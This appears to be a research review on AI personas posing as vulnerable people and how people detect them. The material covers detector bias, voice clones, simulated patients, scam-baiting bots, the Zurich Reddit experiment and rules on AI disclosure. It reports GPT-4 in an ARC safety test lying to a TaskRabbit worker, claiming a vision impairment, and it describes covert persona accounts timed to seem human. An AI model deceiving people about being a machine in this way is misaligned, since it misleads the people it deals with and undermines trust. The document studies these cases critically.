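Detection software can mistake non-native English for AI writing, but these errors are weak evidence of how people judge such writing. The best-known study of them, by Liang and colleagues (2023), forms a chapter of the thesis *Computational Approaches to Understanding Large Language Model Impact on Writing* (2025). Detectors wrongly flagged as AI-generated more than half of a set of essays that non-native speakers had written for the TOEFL, an English exam, but made almost no errors on essays by American eighth-graders. The detectors flagged far fewer of the TOEFL essays after the researchers had ChatGPT improve their vocabulary.

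Later research partly supports the finding. *Same Origin, Different Verdicts* cites a 2026 comparison in which sixteen detectors labelled essays by English learners as AI-generated more often than other essays. *Detecting AI-Generated Essays in Writing Assessment* (2026) counters that Liang's dataset was small and that carefully built detectors need not be biased against non-native writers.

The choice of detector seems to matter a great deal. Park, Jeong and Kim (2026), in *Style as a Confound*, ran 13 detectors on academic manuscripts that non-native speakers had written between 2018 and 2022, mostly before ChatGPT existed. The share wrongly flagged as AI-written ranged from 0% to 100% across detectors. They also tested versions of the same manuscripts corrected by native-speaking editors. The corrections lowered one detector's error rate from 16.7% to 7.6% but raised another's from 25.2%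 to 31.6%. If non-native English itself set off the detectors, the corrections should have lowered both rates.

A detector that flags a bot posing as a learner may also flag most real learners, so its result is hard to interpret without comparable text from real learners. Detectors are also much less accurate on short texts, which makes chat messages harder to classify.

### Accents and cloned voices

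People are only moderately good at recognising cloned voices, even without an unusual accent to confuse them. In *People are poorly equipped to detect AI-powered voice clones* (2024), listeners correctly identified 67.4% of real recordings and 60.8% of clones. That gives a d' of about 0.7, slightly worse than players did against the text bots in the Human or Not game, with almost no response bias.

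Voice clones have improved since then. Queen Mary University of London's *AI-generated voices now indistinguishable from real human voices* describes a study in which clones could sound as real as human voices but not more real, unlike the generated profiles that seemed more human than real ones. Listeners also thought the AI voices sounded more dominant than the human ones. That might suit a scammer posing as a police officer, but it's a poor fit for a frail or frightened character.

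Cloning also appears to weaken strong accents. Yang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Acoustic and Perceptual Differences Between Standard and Accented Speech*, used three commercial systems to clone the voices of 20 speakers of standard Mandarin and 20 with heavy regional accents. The 67 listeners thought clones of accented speakers resembled the originals less closely than clones of standard speakers did. Clones were easier to understand than the originals, and the gain was larger for accented speech.

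A caller with a cloned accent may therefore sound suspiciously clear to someone from the same region, but a stranger who has never heard the original speaker has little chance of noticing. Yang and colleagues excluded listeners from the same broad dialect region as the accented speakers, who were the people best placed to hear what was missing. The study shows how cloning changes an accent, but because listeners weren't asked whether a voice was human or AI, it doesn't show whether an accent makes a clone harder to detect. It also covered only regional accents, not foreign ones.

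### Distress in text and speech

Telling a model to be sympathetic doesn't necessarily make it seem more human. After their first experiments, Kleinberg and colleagues tested whether empathy explained why some texts seemed human. They concluded that a model could write more empathetically without seeming more human, and vice versa. However, the writers were advising a friend about the friend's problems, whereas a persona in distress would describe its own suffering, which might affect readers differently.

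Expressing distress might help an agent pass as human. Readers in the profile experiments associated first-person writing, family and warmth with human authors, and a person describing their own misery offers at least two of these. The students in Vermont also largely agreed that AI writing lacked emotion and opinions. But the few who mentioned emotion in AI writing described failed attempts at it, such as text that "tries and fails" to be emotional. A clumsy display of grief could therefore make people more suspicious than no grief at all.

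How much emotion is too much also varies. Morgenstern and colleagues compared the students with Wikipedia editors, who had flagged articles as AI-generated 11,882 times. The editors often complained that a text was too enthusiastic or promotional, while the students complained that AI was too neutral. Distress probably makes a bot more convincing in a private chat than in a formal complaint or a job application.

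In speech, emotion seems to make people answer "human" whether or not the voice is human. In *Can You Tell It's AI?* (2026), participants listened to scam calls, some recorded by humans and others generated by AI. They often mistook expressive AI recordings for human and restrained human recordings for AI. This looks more like a change in response bias than in sensitivity, as with rudeness in the Human or Not game.

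The caller's claimed role also affected participants' judgements. Some judged a recording to be AI-generated, regardless of how the voice sounded, because they assumed that banks use automated systems. A bot posing as a relative or neighbour would avoid that assumption, whether it sounded desperate or cheerful.

A cloned voice may also fail to convey distress. In *A barrier or a booster?* (2026), listeners recognised happiness, sadness and anger less accurately in cloned Mandarin voices than in human ones. If a clone's despair sounds flat, the caller may get less sympathy and seem more like a machine. But the listeners' task was to name the emotion, so the study doesn't show how many would have recognised the voice as a clone.

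### Simulated psychiatric patients

Researchers have built many simulated patients from language models to train clinicians and test AI interviewers. These are the most developed personas with an illness, and experts generally find them realistic. In *PSYCHE* (Lee, Lim and colleagues, 2025), ten psychiatrists interviewed simulated patients covering seven disorders and judged that the patients matched their intended profiles on 93% of points on average. In *DIPSY* (Shin, Kang and colleagues, 2026), three clinical psychologists rated 46 conversations, giving them 4.65 out of 5 for realism.

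How researchers write a persona makes a large difference to how authentic it seems. In *From Dialogue to Diagnostic Hypotheses*, Mohammadi, Akrami Shamsabadi and colleagues (2026) simulated each of 30 patients in two ways. One version had only the raw case notes and an instruction to play the role. The other had a full life story and rules about what to volunteer, what to admit only when asked and what to hold back at first. Two experts rated the simple version 3.47 out of 5 for authenticity and the detailed version 4.50. They noticed artificial expression in 12 of the 30 simple interviews and 2 of the detailed ones, and excessive disclosure in 11 and 3 respectively. Disclosing too much too soon apparently makes a simulated patient easy to recognise as unrealistic.

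Models also play some illnesses better than others. In the study by Lee and colleagues, several psychiatrists praised the simulated patients with depression for their brevity. The simulated patients with mania were less convincing. They showed racing, disordered thoughts only when an interviewer prompted them to keep talking, and they remained fairly cooperative about getting help even though they were instructed to deny being ill. A bot has a reason to say little when it plays a depressed patient, but to play a manic one it must be chaotic and difficult, which is unlike how AI assistants usually behave.

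None of these three teams asked experts to tell simulated patients from real ones, although PARRY's transcript test in the 1970s had included real patients for comparison. The scores show that the patients seemed plausible to people rating a simulation, which is easier than deceiving a suspicious judge.

*The Average Patient* (2026) made that comparison by having 17 models answer questionnaires as patients and comparing them with real respondents who had the same total scores. One of the questionnaires, the PHQ-9, rates nine symptoms of depression from 0 (not at all) to 3 (nearly every day). A real person might reach a total of 18 with six symptoms rated 3 and three rated 0, while a simulated patient is more likely to score about 2 on all nine.

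| Depression symptoms | Simulated patients | Real people with the same totals |
|---|---|---|
| "Not at all" answers (totals of 15 to 24) | 0–4.5% | 10–15% |
| Questionnaires reporting all of the first eight symptoms | 99–100% | 47–62% |
| Interviews in which raters found all eight | 97.5–100% | 49–85% |

Across all the questionnaires, real people with the same total varied 1.5 to 11 times as much as simulated ones. *The Average Patient* explains this with a limit from information theory, where H measures how varied the answers are, in bits:

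H(all answers) ≤ information from the persona + sum of H(each answer, given the persona)

Simulated patients can differ from each other only if their personas differ in ways that affect the answers, or if the model answers somewhat randomly. A persona that only names one of four levels of severity supplies at most 2 bits of information, and the models tended to give the same answer to a question each time. On 63% to 85% of the depression questions, their most likely answer was the level that matched the stated severity. Even with 400 more detailed personas, taken from published client descriptions, the models produced only 43% to 68% as many different answer patterns as there were clients, compared with 97% to 98% for real respondents.

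This is why one transcript can be convincing while a set of them reveals the simulation. If nearly all simulated patients report all eight symptoms and 49% of real ones do, a full set of symptoms is only about twice as likely from a simulated patient. A clinician who started from even odds would be 67% sure that the patient was simulated. After ten such patients in a row from the same source, the odds of simulation would be roughly 1,000 to 1. If 85% of real patients had all eight symptoms, ten in a row would give odds of only about 4 to 1. The pattern should be most revealing when the characters are moderately ill, because severely depressed people do have most of the symptoms.

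People are apparently better at this kind of pretence. *The Average Patient* also used data from injured students and from students who had agreed to feign an injury for a tuition discount. The feigners answered "not at all" to questions about post-traumatic symptoms 0.90 times as often as injured students with the same totals. Models playing an injured student did so at most 0.37 times as often. A statistical classifier could tell 16 of the 17 models from the injured students but couldn't detect the feigners. With only 39 feigners and few injured students to compare them with, the classifier could have missed a moderate difference.

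The comparison therefore has both a matched human control and human actors. However, it tests answers to a form, and a bot in a chat rarely has to go through a list of symptoms. Giving the models real people's symptom profiles restored half to two thirds of the missing variation in interviews, so the weakness comes partly from personas that lacked detail.

### Impairment and the imitation games

The sociologist Harry Collins and colleagues used Turing's game to study how well people understand lives unlike their own. In some games, blind people posed as sighted before sighted judges, and in others, sighted people posed as blind before blind judges. The blind players were much better at passing. They had spent their lives surrounded by sighted people's conversation, while most sighted people rarely hear blind people talk about their lives.

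These games suggest that a false claim of impairment is easy to expose if the judge shares the impairment. But a bot that claims to be blind will mostly meet sighted people, who are less likely to catch it.

Unlike a sighted impostor, a language model has trained on a good deal of writing by blind people. It is therefore more like the blind players, who learned to talk about sight without seeing. The versions of the game with language models give mixed evidence on how convincingly a model can talk about experiences it hasn't had. The model that posed as a rock climber couldn't talk convincingly about fear. In the Finnish Turing test, judges relied on bodily or sensory experience in 14 rounds and were right as often as wrong. Neither character had an impairment, so these games don't show how well a model could pass as blind when questioned by blind people.

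Sharing a trait may not make someone a good judge. Segersven and Henttonen argue that judges need an active community with a shared way of talking, which gives them common standards for recognising a member. Members of a long-running patients' group may have such standards, while someone with a rare illness who has never met another patient may not. They also warn that insiders can misjudge if their ideas about AI are out of date. A stroke survivor who believes that AI never breaks off mid-sentence could be fooled by an agent that does.

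Where a community has shared standards, even long exposure may not be enough for an outsider to pass as a member. In earlier games in Finland, second-generation Finnish Somalis, who had grown up in the country, had difficulty posing as members of the Finnish majority. But the judges in those games had learned to detect human outsiders, and Finnish judges who applied similar language standards to GPT-5.2 were wrong more often than right.

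### Children's language

None of the studies above had people compare a model's imitation of a child with a real child's messages. A fair test would need real children's messages as a matched control and would have to separate the effect of a childlike style from that of the claimed age.

Detection software offers some indirect evidence. The detectors in Liang's study made almost no errors on the eighth-graders' essays, so being about 13 did not in itself make a writer look like a machine. When the researchers had ChatGPT simplify the essays' vocabulary to resemble a non-native speaker's, the detectors flagged many more of them. It is hard to tell whether the simpler words or ChatGPT's rewriting caused the increase.

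Basu, Zhang and Raheja (2025), in *BAID*, tested four detectors on over 200,000 samples sorted by categories such as age, school grade and dialect. They also generated versions that kept each text's content and imitated the style of the writer's group. The detectors' performance differed consistently between groups. Recall was especially low for underrepresented groups, so the detectors probably missed many machine-written texts in those groups' styles. A childlike style might therefore help a bot evade some software, but this is little evidence of whether it would fool a parent or teacher.

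### When real people seem like machines

Real people also have the traits that bots can imitate, and some of them are already falsely accused of using AI. *The misclassification of autistic writing as AI-generated* (Chambers and Kelley, 2026) describes a professor who was accused because of their emails and who said that autistic people often have this experience. An autistic student whose professor had wrongly accused her thought her "formulaic" writing might resemble AI. Both were accused of using AI to write, not of being bots, but the clues are similar.

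The accusations may be related to what people expect of AI. Clinical descriptions of autism mention formal, rigid and repetitive language, and the students in Vermont named excessive formality as a sign of AI. Chambers and Kelley tested whether software shows the same association by running about 60,000 Reddit posts through a detector OpenAI released in 2019. It flagged 1.9% of posts from forums for autistic people and 1.5% of posts from comparable general forums. After they cut posts to equal length, the figures were 1.7% and 1.2%. The difference is statistically reliable but small, the detector is very old, and the researchers had to guess who was autistic from the forum.

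Evidence that human judges mistake non-native speakers for machines is mostly anecdotal, such as the international student whom a contest judge took for a machine in 2008. The profile experiments add a broader reason for concern, because readers treated bad grammar as a sign of AI even though it was slightly more common in human writing. Young people are also at risk. Chambers and Kelley cite a 2023 survey in which 10% of American teenagers said someone had falsely accused them of using AI for schoolwork. The rate among Black teenagers was twice that among white and Latino teenagers.

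Listeners in the scam-call study often mistook restrained human voices for AI. Depression and Parkinson's disease can flatten a person's speech, so the study is indirect evidence that a real patient could sound more like a machine than a bot imitating suffering would. Nonsense and repetition, the most useful clues in the profile experiments, aren't reliable signs of AI either, because both can be symptoms of dementia.

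Advising people to distrust these signs would therefore do a lot of harm for little gain. Suppose, with invented figures, that an online support group has 1,000 members, of whom 150 are real people who write poor English and 20 are bots, half of them posing as learners. If moderators challenge everyone whose English is poor, they will challenge 160 members, 94% of them real people, and catch only half the bots. The bots' operators can switch to a different persona the next day, and the moderators would then be challenging only the 150 real learners.

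## Deployed systems and reported cases

Several automated agents have posed as vulnerable people to members of the public who had not agreed to a test. There is little evidence of how many people noticed they were dealing with a machine, and most of it comes from whoever ran the agent.

| Agent | Persona | People it met | Known to have noticed | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenny | Old man who is hard of hearing | Callers in 200 published calls | 11 said so | Recordings its operator chose to publish |
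| Daisy | Talkative grandmother | Over 1,000 scam callers | Unknown | Company announcements |
| Email scam-baiter | Ten invented fraud victims | 1,285 scammers who replied | Unknown | Message database |
| GPT-4 | Person with poor sight | 1 hired worker | 1 asked | Testers' transcript |
| Zurich accounts | Various, including an abuse survivor | Unknown number of Reddit users | None, according to the researchers | Researchers' draft |

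### Lenny

Lenny is a set of 16 recordings of an old man's voice, which people can play to telemarketers and scammers by transferring the call. The program waits until the caller has been silent for about a second and a half, then plays the next recording regardless of what the caller said. After the sixteenth, it goes back to the fifth and loops from there.

Sahin, Relieu and Francillon (2017), in *Using chatbots against voice spam*, studied transcripts of 200 calls with Lenny, a chatbot that plays recordings. On average, callers stayed on the line for 10 minutes and 13 seconds and heard 27 recordings, so a typical caller heard some of them twice. Only 11 callers (about 5%) said they were talking to a recording or an automated system. Seven thought Lenny had dementia or tried to reach his nurse, and four asked if he was playing a prank on them.

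The dementia diagnoses are a clear case of a persona making a machine's errors seem human. People with dementia may tell the same story twice, so listeners can mistake a recording's exact repetition for a symptom. PARRY's random replies may have passed as human for a similar reason.

Sahin and colleagues mainly credit the design of the recordings. Lenny starts by saying he can't hear well, which makes callers repeat themselves, and then says "yes" twice. Telemarketers tend to open with questions that invite a "yes", so his answers usually fit. Callers also followed scripts and wanted to reach the point of sale, so they had little interest in Lenny as a person. His age helped by explaining his hesitations and misunderstandings, but a younger character could have had other excuses. Sahin and colleagues suggest that a bot could blame a bad connection or an interruption at home when it asks callers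 to repeat themselves.

The 5% detection rate is probably too low, because Lenny's operator chose which calls to publish and those calls were unusually long. Callers who saw through Lenny quickly would mostly have made short calls, which are less entertaining. The system's log covers 19,402 calls over 18 months. Of these, 78% lasted less than two minutes, often because of a forwarding fault or because no human caller came on the line. The remaining 4,094 calls averaged 5.6 minutes, about half the length of the published ones. In Vice's *The Story of Lenny, the Internet's Favorite Telemarketing Troll*, the operator says that only 1 to 2% of calls last longer than ten minutes.

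The figure also leaves out callers who realised they were talking to a recording but didn't say so. In 89% of the scam calls, the caller hung up without saying goodbye, and we can't tell how many did so for that reason. Some callers stayed on the line after recognising the recording, and two of them remarked that they were still getting paid.

### Daisy and the email scam-baiters

In November 2024, the British mobile operator O2 launched Daisy, a voice bot that talks to scam callers as a grandmother with long stories about her family. Virgin Media O2, the operator's parent company, called it "completely indistinguishable from a real person" and said it had kept numerous fraudsters on the phone for 40 minutes at a time. By January 2025, it had talked to more than 1,000 scam callers, according to ISPreview's *O2 UK Reveals First Insights from AI Granny* (2025).

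Neither figure shows how many callers realised that Daisy was a machine. The 40-minute calls are presumably her best ones, and long calls are weak evidence of realism, since one call with Lenny lasted an hour even though Lenny couldn't understand anything the caller said. The programmer Simon Willison (2025) wrote on his blog that he found it hard to tell from the announcement whether Daisy was a lasting project or a marketing gimmick.

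Researchers have published much fuller results for a system that answers fraudsters by email. Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah (2025), in *Send to which account?*, analysed five months of messages in which ChatGPT wrote as one of ten invented victims, who differed in background and tone. The system wrote to 2,638 addresses that scammers had used, and 1,285 answered. The aim was to get the details of the bank accounts into which scammers wanted their victims to pay, so that banks could block them. Siadati and colleagues report that 32% of the scammers who answered gave such details. (Their count of 466 successes would make it 36%, so the figures don't quite agree.)

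Sending account details is better evidence that a scammer believes the persona than staying on a long call, because the scammer must think there is some chance of being paid. The evidence is still indirect, since a scammer with doubts may send the details anyway. Scammers who didn't send details may not have spotted a bot. About half of the addresses that never answered were already dead, and a scammer may drop a conversation for a more promising victim.

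For 120 days, the system sent ChatGPT's messages unedited after a person had checked them for safety. For another 34 days, staff could rewrite them first. The disclosure rate was 31% when messages were sent unedited and 34% when staff could rewrite them. That difference could easily be chance, so human editing wasn't essential to keep scammers interested. Siadati and colleagues compare these two methods but not the ten characters, so their results don't show whether a frail or confused victim would have done better than a busy one.

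Email fraud of this kind requires little of a persona because the median conversation has only nine messages. Other scammers spend weeks or months building a relationship before they take the victim's money. For *Victim as a Service*, Spokoyny, Vogler and colleagues (2025) built CHATTERBOX, a system that talks to these scammers, and found that it had to satisfy or evade "milestones" that scammers expect a victim to reach. An old or ill persona might have good excuses for avoiding some milestones, but a scammer has little reason to continue with a victim who can never reach them.

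### The worker who asked GPT-4 if it was a robot

The best-known case of a language model claiming to have an impairment comes from a safety test that OpenAI described when it released GPT-4 in March 2023. The Alignment Research Center, a non-profit organisation, was testing whether the model could acquire resources and act on its own. During the test, the model told a hired worker that it had a vision impairment. Alignment Research Center's *The TaskRabbit example* shows that the testers contributed substantially, though many retellings make it sound as if the model devised and carried out the plan alone.

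Researchers told an AI model that it couldn't solve CAPTCHAs, the puzzles websites use to keep out bots, because it couldn't process images. They instructed it to hire a human to open an account with a CAPTCHA-solving service. They also gave it a false name, a debit card, $250 and an account on TaskRabbit, a site for hiring people for small jobs. The model had no working browser, so a researcher carried out its commands and typed back what appeared on the screen.

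The worker opened the account, but logging in required another CAPTCHA. The model proposed delegating the CAPTCHA to another copy of itself. A researcher replaced that proposal with a statement that the worker knew how to solve CAPTCHAs. The model returned to the worker, who solved one. When another CAPTCHA appeared, the worker asked, with a laughing emoji, whether he was dealing with a robot.

The model then reasoned that it should not reveal that it was a robot and should make up an excuse. It told the worker that it had a vision impairment that made the images hard to see. OpenAI, quoted in Business Insider, explained that the model reasoned like this "when prompted to reason out loud". The published transcript contains no instruction to lie about being a robot or to claim an impairment, though the Center withheld the exact wording of its prompts. The testers had therefore created the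 false identity and the need for help, but the model apparently made up the excuse itself.

Poor sight was a good excuse because it gave a normal human reason for the model's real need for help with a CAPTCHA, which would be suspicious in a sighted adult. The worker sent the solution about five minutes after asking his question.

The transcript doesn't record what he believed, so it is unclear whether the excuse changed his mind. He had already solved one CAPTCHA without any explanation, he was being paid, and his question may have been a joke. Cox's *GPT-4 Hired Unwitting TaskRabbit Worker* quotes the end of OpenAI's description, where the human provides the results. But the CAPTCHA had expired by the time the model submitted the answer, and the researcher stopped the test there.

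This case involves one person, so it can't show how often such an excuse works, but it shows that a model can adopt a vulnerable-seeming persona mid-conversation in response to suspicion. In the other cases, every persona was in place before anyone asked a question.

### The Zurich experiment on Reddit

Between November 2024 and March 2025, University of Zurich researchers measuring persuasion secretly used AI accounts to argue with members of r/changemyview, a Reddit forum where people post an opinion and invite others to change it. The accounts' invented identities included a rape victim, a trauma counsellor and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter, according to Retraction Watch's *Experiment using AI-generated posts on Reddit draws fire for ethics concerns* (2025).

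404 Media's *Researchers Secretly Ran a Massive, Unauthorized AI Persuasion Experiment on Reddit Users* reproduces one comment by an AI bot posing as a male survivor of abuse. The supposed survivor writes casually, plays down his own suffering, mostly agrees with the person he is answering and doesn't ask for sympathy. He sounds more like the offhand characters that did well in Turing tests than like a person in distress.

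Jaidka and Ahmed (2026), in *How Far Did They Go?*, used a language model to classify the 1,532 comments from the experiment that Reddit allowed the moderators to release. The accounts claimed an identity in the first person in 43% of these comments, appealed to personal experience in 65%, and relied on formal credentials in only 4%. The identities include ordinary jobs and nationalities, so these totals don't show how many comments came from characters who seemed vulnerable.

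*Can AI Change Your View?* (2025), the researchers' anonymous draft, states that users "never raised concerns" that AI might have written the comments. If true, that is striking for four months of activity, but users had little opportunity to notice and little reason to speak up.

*Reddit slams 'unethical experiment' that deployed secret AI bots in forum* (Ho, 2025) reports that the researchers started with 34 accounts, but the platform shadow-banned 21 of them (62%) within two weeks. Shadow-banned accounts can keep posting, but nobody else sees their posts. Members of the forum therefore saw only some of the accounts, and reportedly questioned none. It is unclear what triggered the bans, which may have had more to do with the behaviour of new accounts than with their writing.

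For each post, the system generated 16 replies, a language model picked the best one, and a researcher reviewed it for harmful content. The system then posted the reply after a random delay, usually about 15 minutes, so that it didn't arrive faster than a person could write it.

The accounts also had very few real conversations. Their 1,532 comments were spread over 1,515 threads, so an account almost always commented only once in a thread. A typical comment was 226 words long. Nobody questioned the supposed abuse survivor over several messages, as a judge in a Turing test could have.

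Readers' silence is also weak evidence that they thought a human had written the comments. The forum has extensive civility rules, and accusing a self-described rape survivor of being a bot would be a serious breach of manners, so readers with doubts could have just scrolled on. The researchers didn't ask readers whether they thought the comments were written by a human. In the team experiment by Yan and colleagues, participants called some teammates AI when asked.

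The draft's main results are about persuasion. Depending on the version of the system, 9% to 18% of its comments earned the mark that members give to comments that change their minds, compared with 3% of human comments. These rates aren't evidence that the personas were convincing, because a reader can be persuaded by an argument without thinking about who wrote it. The draft also doesn't compare comments with and without a claim of trauma.

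Jaidka and Ahmed think the comments had a recognisable pattern. They found disagreement in 93% of them and references to outside sources in 75%, far more than earlier studies had found in human comments on the forum. The forum requires every direct reply to challenge the original post, so the disagreement is weaker evidence than it looks. The references to outside sources may be a better clue, but confirming that requires a comparison with human comments in the same threads, which Jaidka and Ahmed say still needs to be done.

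The researchers told the moderators about the experiment in March 2025, after it had ended, and the moderators told the forum's members in April. The moderators complained to the university and said they would have refused permission. Casey Fiesler, an information scientist at the University of Colorado, called the experiment "one of the worst violations of research ethics I've ever seen". Reddit's chief legal officer announced formal legal demands and banned the accounts.

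The researchers replied that people behave differently when they know they are in an experiment, and that the importance of the subject justified breaking the forum's rules. The university's ethics committee had advised them beforehand to inform participants as far as possible and to follow the platform's rules, but its advice wasn't binding. The researchers used a model to guess users' age, gender and politics, and its prompt, printed in 404 Media's *Reddit Issuing 'Formal Legal Demands' Against Researchers Who Conducted Secret AI Experiment*, falsely stated that those users had given informed consent.

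The university issued a formal warning to the lead researcher. It argued at first that the risks were minimal and that suppressing the results would be disproportionate, but the researchers decided not to publish. The committee said it would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand. Angeliki Kerasidou, a bioethicist at Oxford, told Ho that deception can be justified in research of high social value, but that informed consent is fundamental to respecting people.

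Some of the people harmed are those who really have the traits the bots claimed. Sara Gilbert, who directs research at Cornell University's Citizens and Technology Lab, asked whether members would still trust that they weren't talking to bots. A real survivor who tells their story on the forum now has more reason to fear that readers won't believe it.

### Decoys that pose as children

Charities and police forces use invented children to catch adults who seek sexual contact with minors. In 2013 the Dutch branch of the charity Terre des Hommes put a computer-generated ten-year-old girl called Sweetie into chat rooms. The charity said that about 20,000 men approached her in ten weeks and that it identified 1,000 of them. People typed Sweetie's messages, so the operation showed that an animated image could pass as a child on a webcam but didn't test whether a machine could talk like one. The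 charity later developed an automated version.

According to press reports in 2025, the American company Massive Blue was selling police forces AI characters for undercover work, including one that poses as a 14-year-old boy. Nobody had publicly linked an arrest to the product at that time.

Even if an AI decoy posing as a child led to many arrests, that would be weak evidence of how convincing AI children are in general. The people it catches want to believe that they have found a child. Those who become suspicious have good reason to leave without saying so, and they are probably more worried about a police officer than a machine. A parent or teacher chatting with the same character would have different motives and know much more about children.

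### Distress for gain

Criminals can use the same technology to imitate a relative in trouble, a lonely lover or a sick stranger. Siadati and colleagues cite US Federal Trade Commission figures showing that consumers reported losing more than $12.5 billion to fraud in 2024, a quarter more than the year before. That total covers fraud of every kind, and nobody can tell from it how much was lost to machines posing as people, because victims often don't know what they were talking to.

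In 2023 Jennifer DeStefano, a mother from Arizona, told a US Senate subcommittee about a call in which she heard what sounded like her teenage daughter sobbing while a man demanded a ransom. The voice convinced her, and she discovered the fraud only when she found that her daughter was safe. She concluded that the voice was a clone. Without a recording, an outsider can't tell whether she heard a clone or an actor whose crying sounded right to a terrified parent.

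Such a caller also differs from most of the personas discussed so far by imitating a particular person whose voice the listener knows well. Sounding distressed may help the caller by making the listener panic and by explaining why the voice sounds strange. The laboratory study of scam calls couldn't reproduce that panic, because its listeners had no reason to fear for a child.

Romance fraud leaves more text behind, but the victim still sees only one side of it. A scammer may write some messages and use a model for others, so the victim may be talking to both a human and a machine. The simulation by Gressel and colleagues showed that the character needn't seem vulnerable at first. Distress usually comes late, when the supposed lover needs money for an emergency, and by then the victim may have trusted the character for months.

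Suspicion of bots also harms honest people. In one online thread collected in *RealityTest*, a user of the dating app Bumble says their match took them for an AI and stopped replying. The match presumably believes they spotted a bot, so researchers who relied only on such reports would record this mistake as a correct detection.

Invented patients are even harder to attribute to a person or a bot. People faked illnesses in online support groups long before chatbots could, and the psychiatrist Marc Feldman named the behaviour "Munchausen by internet" in 2000. A group that catches a member contradicting themselves about an illness will probably conclude that a person is lying, even if the member is a bot.

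### What goes uncounted

The Zurich accounts became public because the researchers disclosed them. Otherwise, the 13 accounts that escaped the shadow bans might still pass for people. The public record therefore consists of bots that their operators disclosed and bots that failed badly enough to be noticed. It lacks the most successful secret bots and most of the failures, since companies have little reason to publicize them and scammers won't report a bot posing as a grandmother.

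The share of people who say they have noticed a bot depends on two things:

share who say so = share who notice × share of those who speak up

In an invented example, 1,000 people talk to a bot posing as a confused old man, and another 1,000 talk to one posing as a pushy salesman. In each group, 300 people realise that they are talking to a machine. Only 30 of them say so to the old man, because accusing him would be cruel if they were wrong, while 150 say so to the salesman. Judged by accusations, the old man seems five times as hard to detect, although people recognise both bots equally often.

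The same problem affects Lenny's 5% and the Zurich accounts' zero. People's silence doesn't mean that the bot was hard to recognise, though it may be all a scammer or a covert researcher needs.

People's motives also make these cases harder to interpret. Telemarketers want a sale, the TaskRabbit worker wanted his fee, and members of r/changemyview wanted a good argument, so all of them had reasons to keep talking whether they were dealing with a person or a bot. If a bot offers people nothing they want, they might leave within a minute, whatever its persona.

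None of these operators published results for a second persona under the same conditions, or for real people with the same trait. We don't know how many telemarketers would accuse a real 80-year-old with poor hearing of being a recording. Scam-baiting bots should allow a fairer comparison of personas. Sahin and colleagues mention a paid service called Jolly Roger, which already answers telemarketers with several characters. If such a service assigned callers to its characters at random and published every call, it could at least show which character callers most rarely accuse of being a recording.

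## Whether models should refuse to pose as vulnerable people

Developers can train a language model to refuse a role, unlike Lenny, which only plays its operator's recordings. People disagree about which roles a model should refuse. Some object to any AI passing as human, while others object only if it lies when asked whether it is an AI. Some would specifically forbid personas that seem vulnerable, and others would disregard the persona and judge the effect on the person on the other end.

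### A ban on counterfeit people

The philosopher Daniel Dennett took the strictest view in a 2023 essay for The Atlantic, arguing that the law should forbid both making "counterfeit people" and passing them on. This was his term for AI systems that can pass for real people online. He called them "the most dangerous artifacts in human history", able to destroy economies and even human freedom, in a passage that Daily Nous' *Dennett on AI* reproduces.

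Calling a bot that passes for a person "counterfeit" likens it to forged money. A forged banknote cheats the shopkeeper who accepts it and makes other shopkeepers wary of genuine notes. By the same reasoning, the bot does some damage even if it is polite and gives good advice, because people who learn about it have less reason to trust the next stranger.

According to the blog Philosophical Disquisitions, Dennett objected to all fake people, whether or not they imitate real ones. A ban on that basis would stop models from posing as a healthy accountant as well as a sick child. Schliesser (2023), in *Counterfeit digital persons*, calls Dennett's essay alarmist and notes how scathing it is about an AI community that includes many of Dennett's fans.

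A ban on making counterfeit people would be hard to apply because whether a model passes for a person can depend on its instructions, as GPT-4.5's Turing test results show. The ban would have to cover either nearly every capable model or the instructions themselves, which are a few paragraphs anyone can write. A ban on passing off counterfeit people as real is more practical because it applies to whoever conceals that they are AI, as disclosure laws in some places already do.

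### An honest answer when someone asks

*Disclosure By Design* (Gausen, Wallbridge and colleagues, 2026) defends a more permissive rule, under which a model may play a character but must say that it is an AI when asked directly. The paper distinguishes a system's identity from its role. "Are you a human?" is a question about identity and needs a true answer, because nothing can be both a human and an AI. "Are you my girlfriend?" and "Are you a child?" are questions about the role, which the model may answer in character.

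A weakness of the rule is that it would let a bot posing as a frightened 13-year-old tell a worried stranger that it is a child, as long as the stranger never asks whether it is human. A stranger who asks "Are you a child?" already assumes they are talking to a human, and a yes reinforces that false belief. The same answer is harmless in a game, where the player knows they are talking to a bot.

Gausen and colleagues want the rule built into the model because other safeguards are less dependable. A fraudster can leave out a label that says "AI assistant", and a phone call can't display one. Tools that detect hidden marks in AI output work better after a conversation than during it. The team also considered a standard "safe phrase" that would always make a model identify itself, but rejected it because inexperienced users might be unaware of it and attackers would know exactly which response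 to train out of the model.

They acknowledge that the rule can't help people who never think to ask, such as parents who hear a cloned voice in a kidnapping scam. But a fraudster would still have to either risk being asked or work to suppress the model's answer.

Even people who suspect a bot often don't ask outright. For *RealityTest*, 784 people read or heard the last turn of an invented conversation and then wrote or spoke what they would say next to find out whether the other party was an AI. They asked directly in only 31% of their 3,152 responses. In another 18% they asked something personal, such as whether the other party was married, and in 11% they requested something a bot might not be able to do, such as a video call. In 37% they made no clear attempt to find out.

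Direct questions were especially rare in the dating scenarios, probably because people didn't want to offend a real match. Asking someone who says they are dying whether they are a machine would be even ruder. A rule that applies only when the model is asked is therefore probably least effective for personas that evoke strong pity.

### A stricter rule for vulnerable-seeming personas

That gap is the best reason for a special rule that models should refuse to pose as a child or as someone ill, disabled, distressed or struggling with the language. People give such a persona time, money or comfort only because they believe somebody is suffering.

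Supporters of refusal can also argue that vulnerable personas may be harder to detect, and that their use leads people to doubt those in real need, such as abuse survivors on Reddit after the Zurich experiment.

Bots that pose as vulnerable people can deceive the people they talk to and make people doubt real patients. Fake patients damage real patients' credibility only when people catch them or read about them. So the harder these bots are to detect, the more people each one deceives, but the less suspicion it spreads. Either harm could justify a rule against such impersonation, but its supporters can't assume the worst case of both.

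### Deception and harm as the test

One could instead ask only whether the bot deceives and harms the person it talks to. Psychology students who practise on a simulated patient and novelists who ask for a dying character's last words know they are talking to an AI. Scammers who talk to Daisy don't know, but they lose only time they would have spent defrauding other people.

Research is a harder case. Yan and colleagues had ethical approval to hide AI agents in their teams. Afterwards they explained the deception and offered support, and nobody complained. But the contrarian agents made people feel less safe speaking up and lowered the quality of discussion, whereas the supportive agents improved it. These effects remained after the researchers controlled for how well each participant could detect AI. The harm came from how an agent behaved, whether or not people recognised it as AI, and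 neither kind of agent seemed vulnerable.

The four approaches give different answers about the kinds of bot that people have already built:

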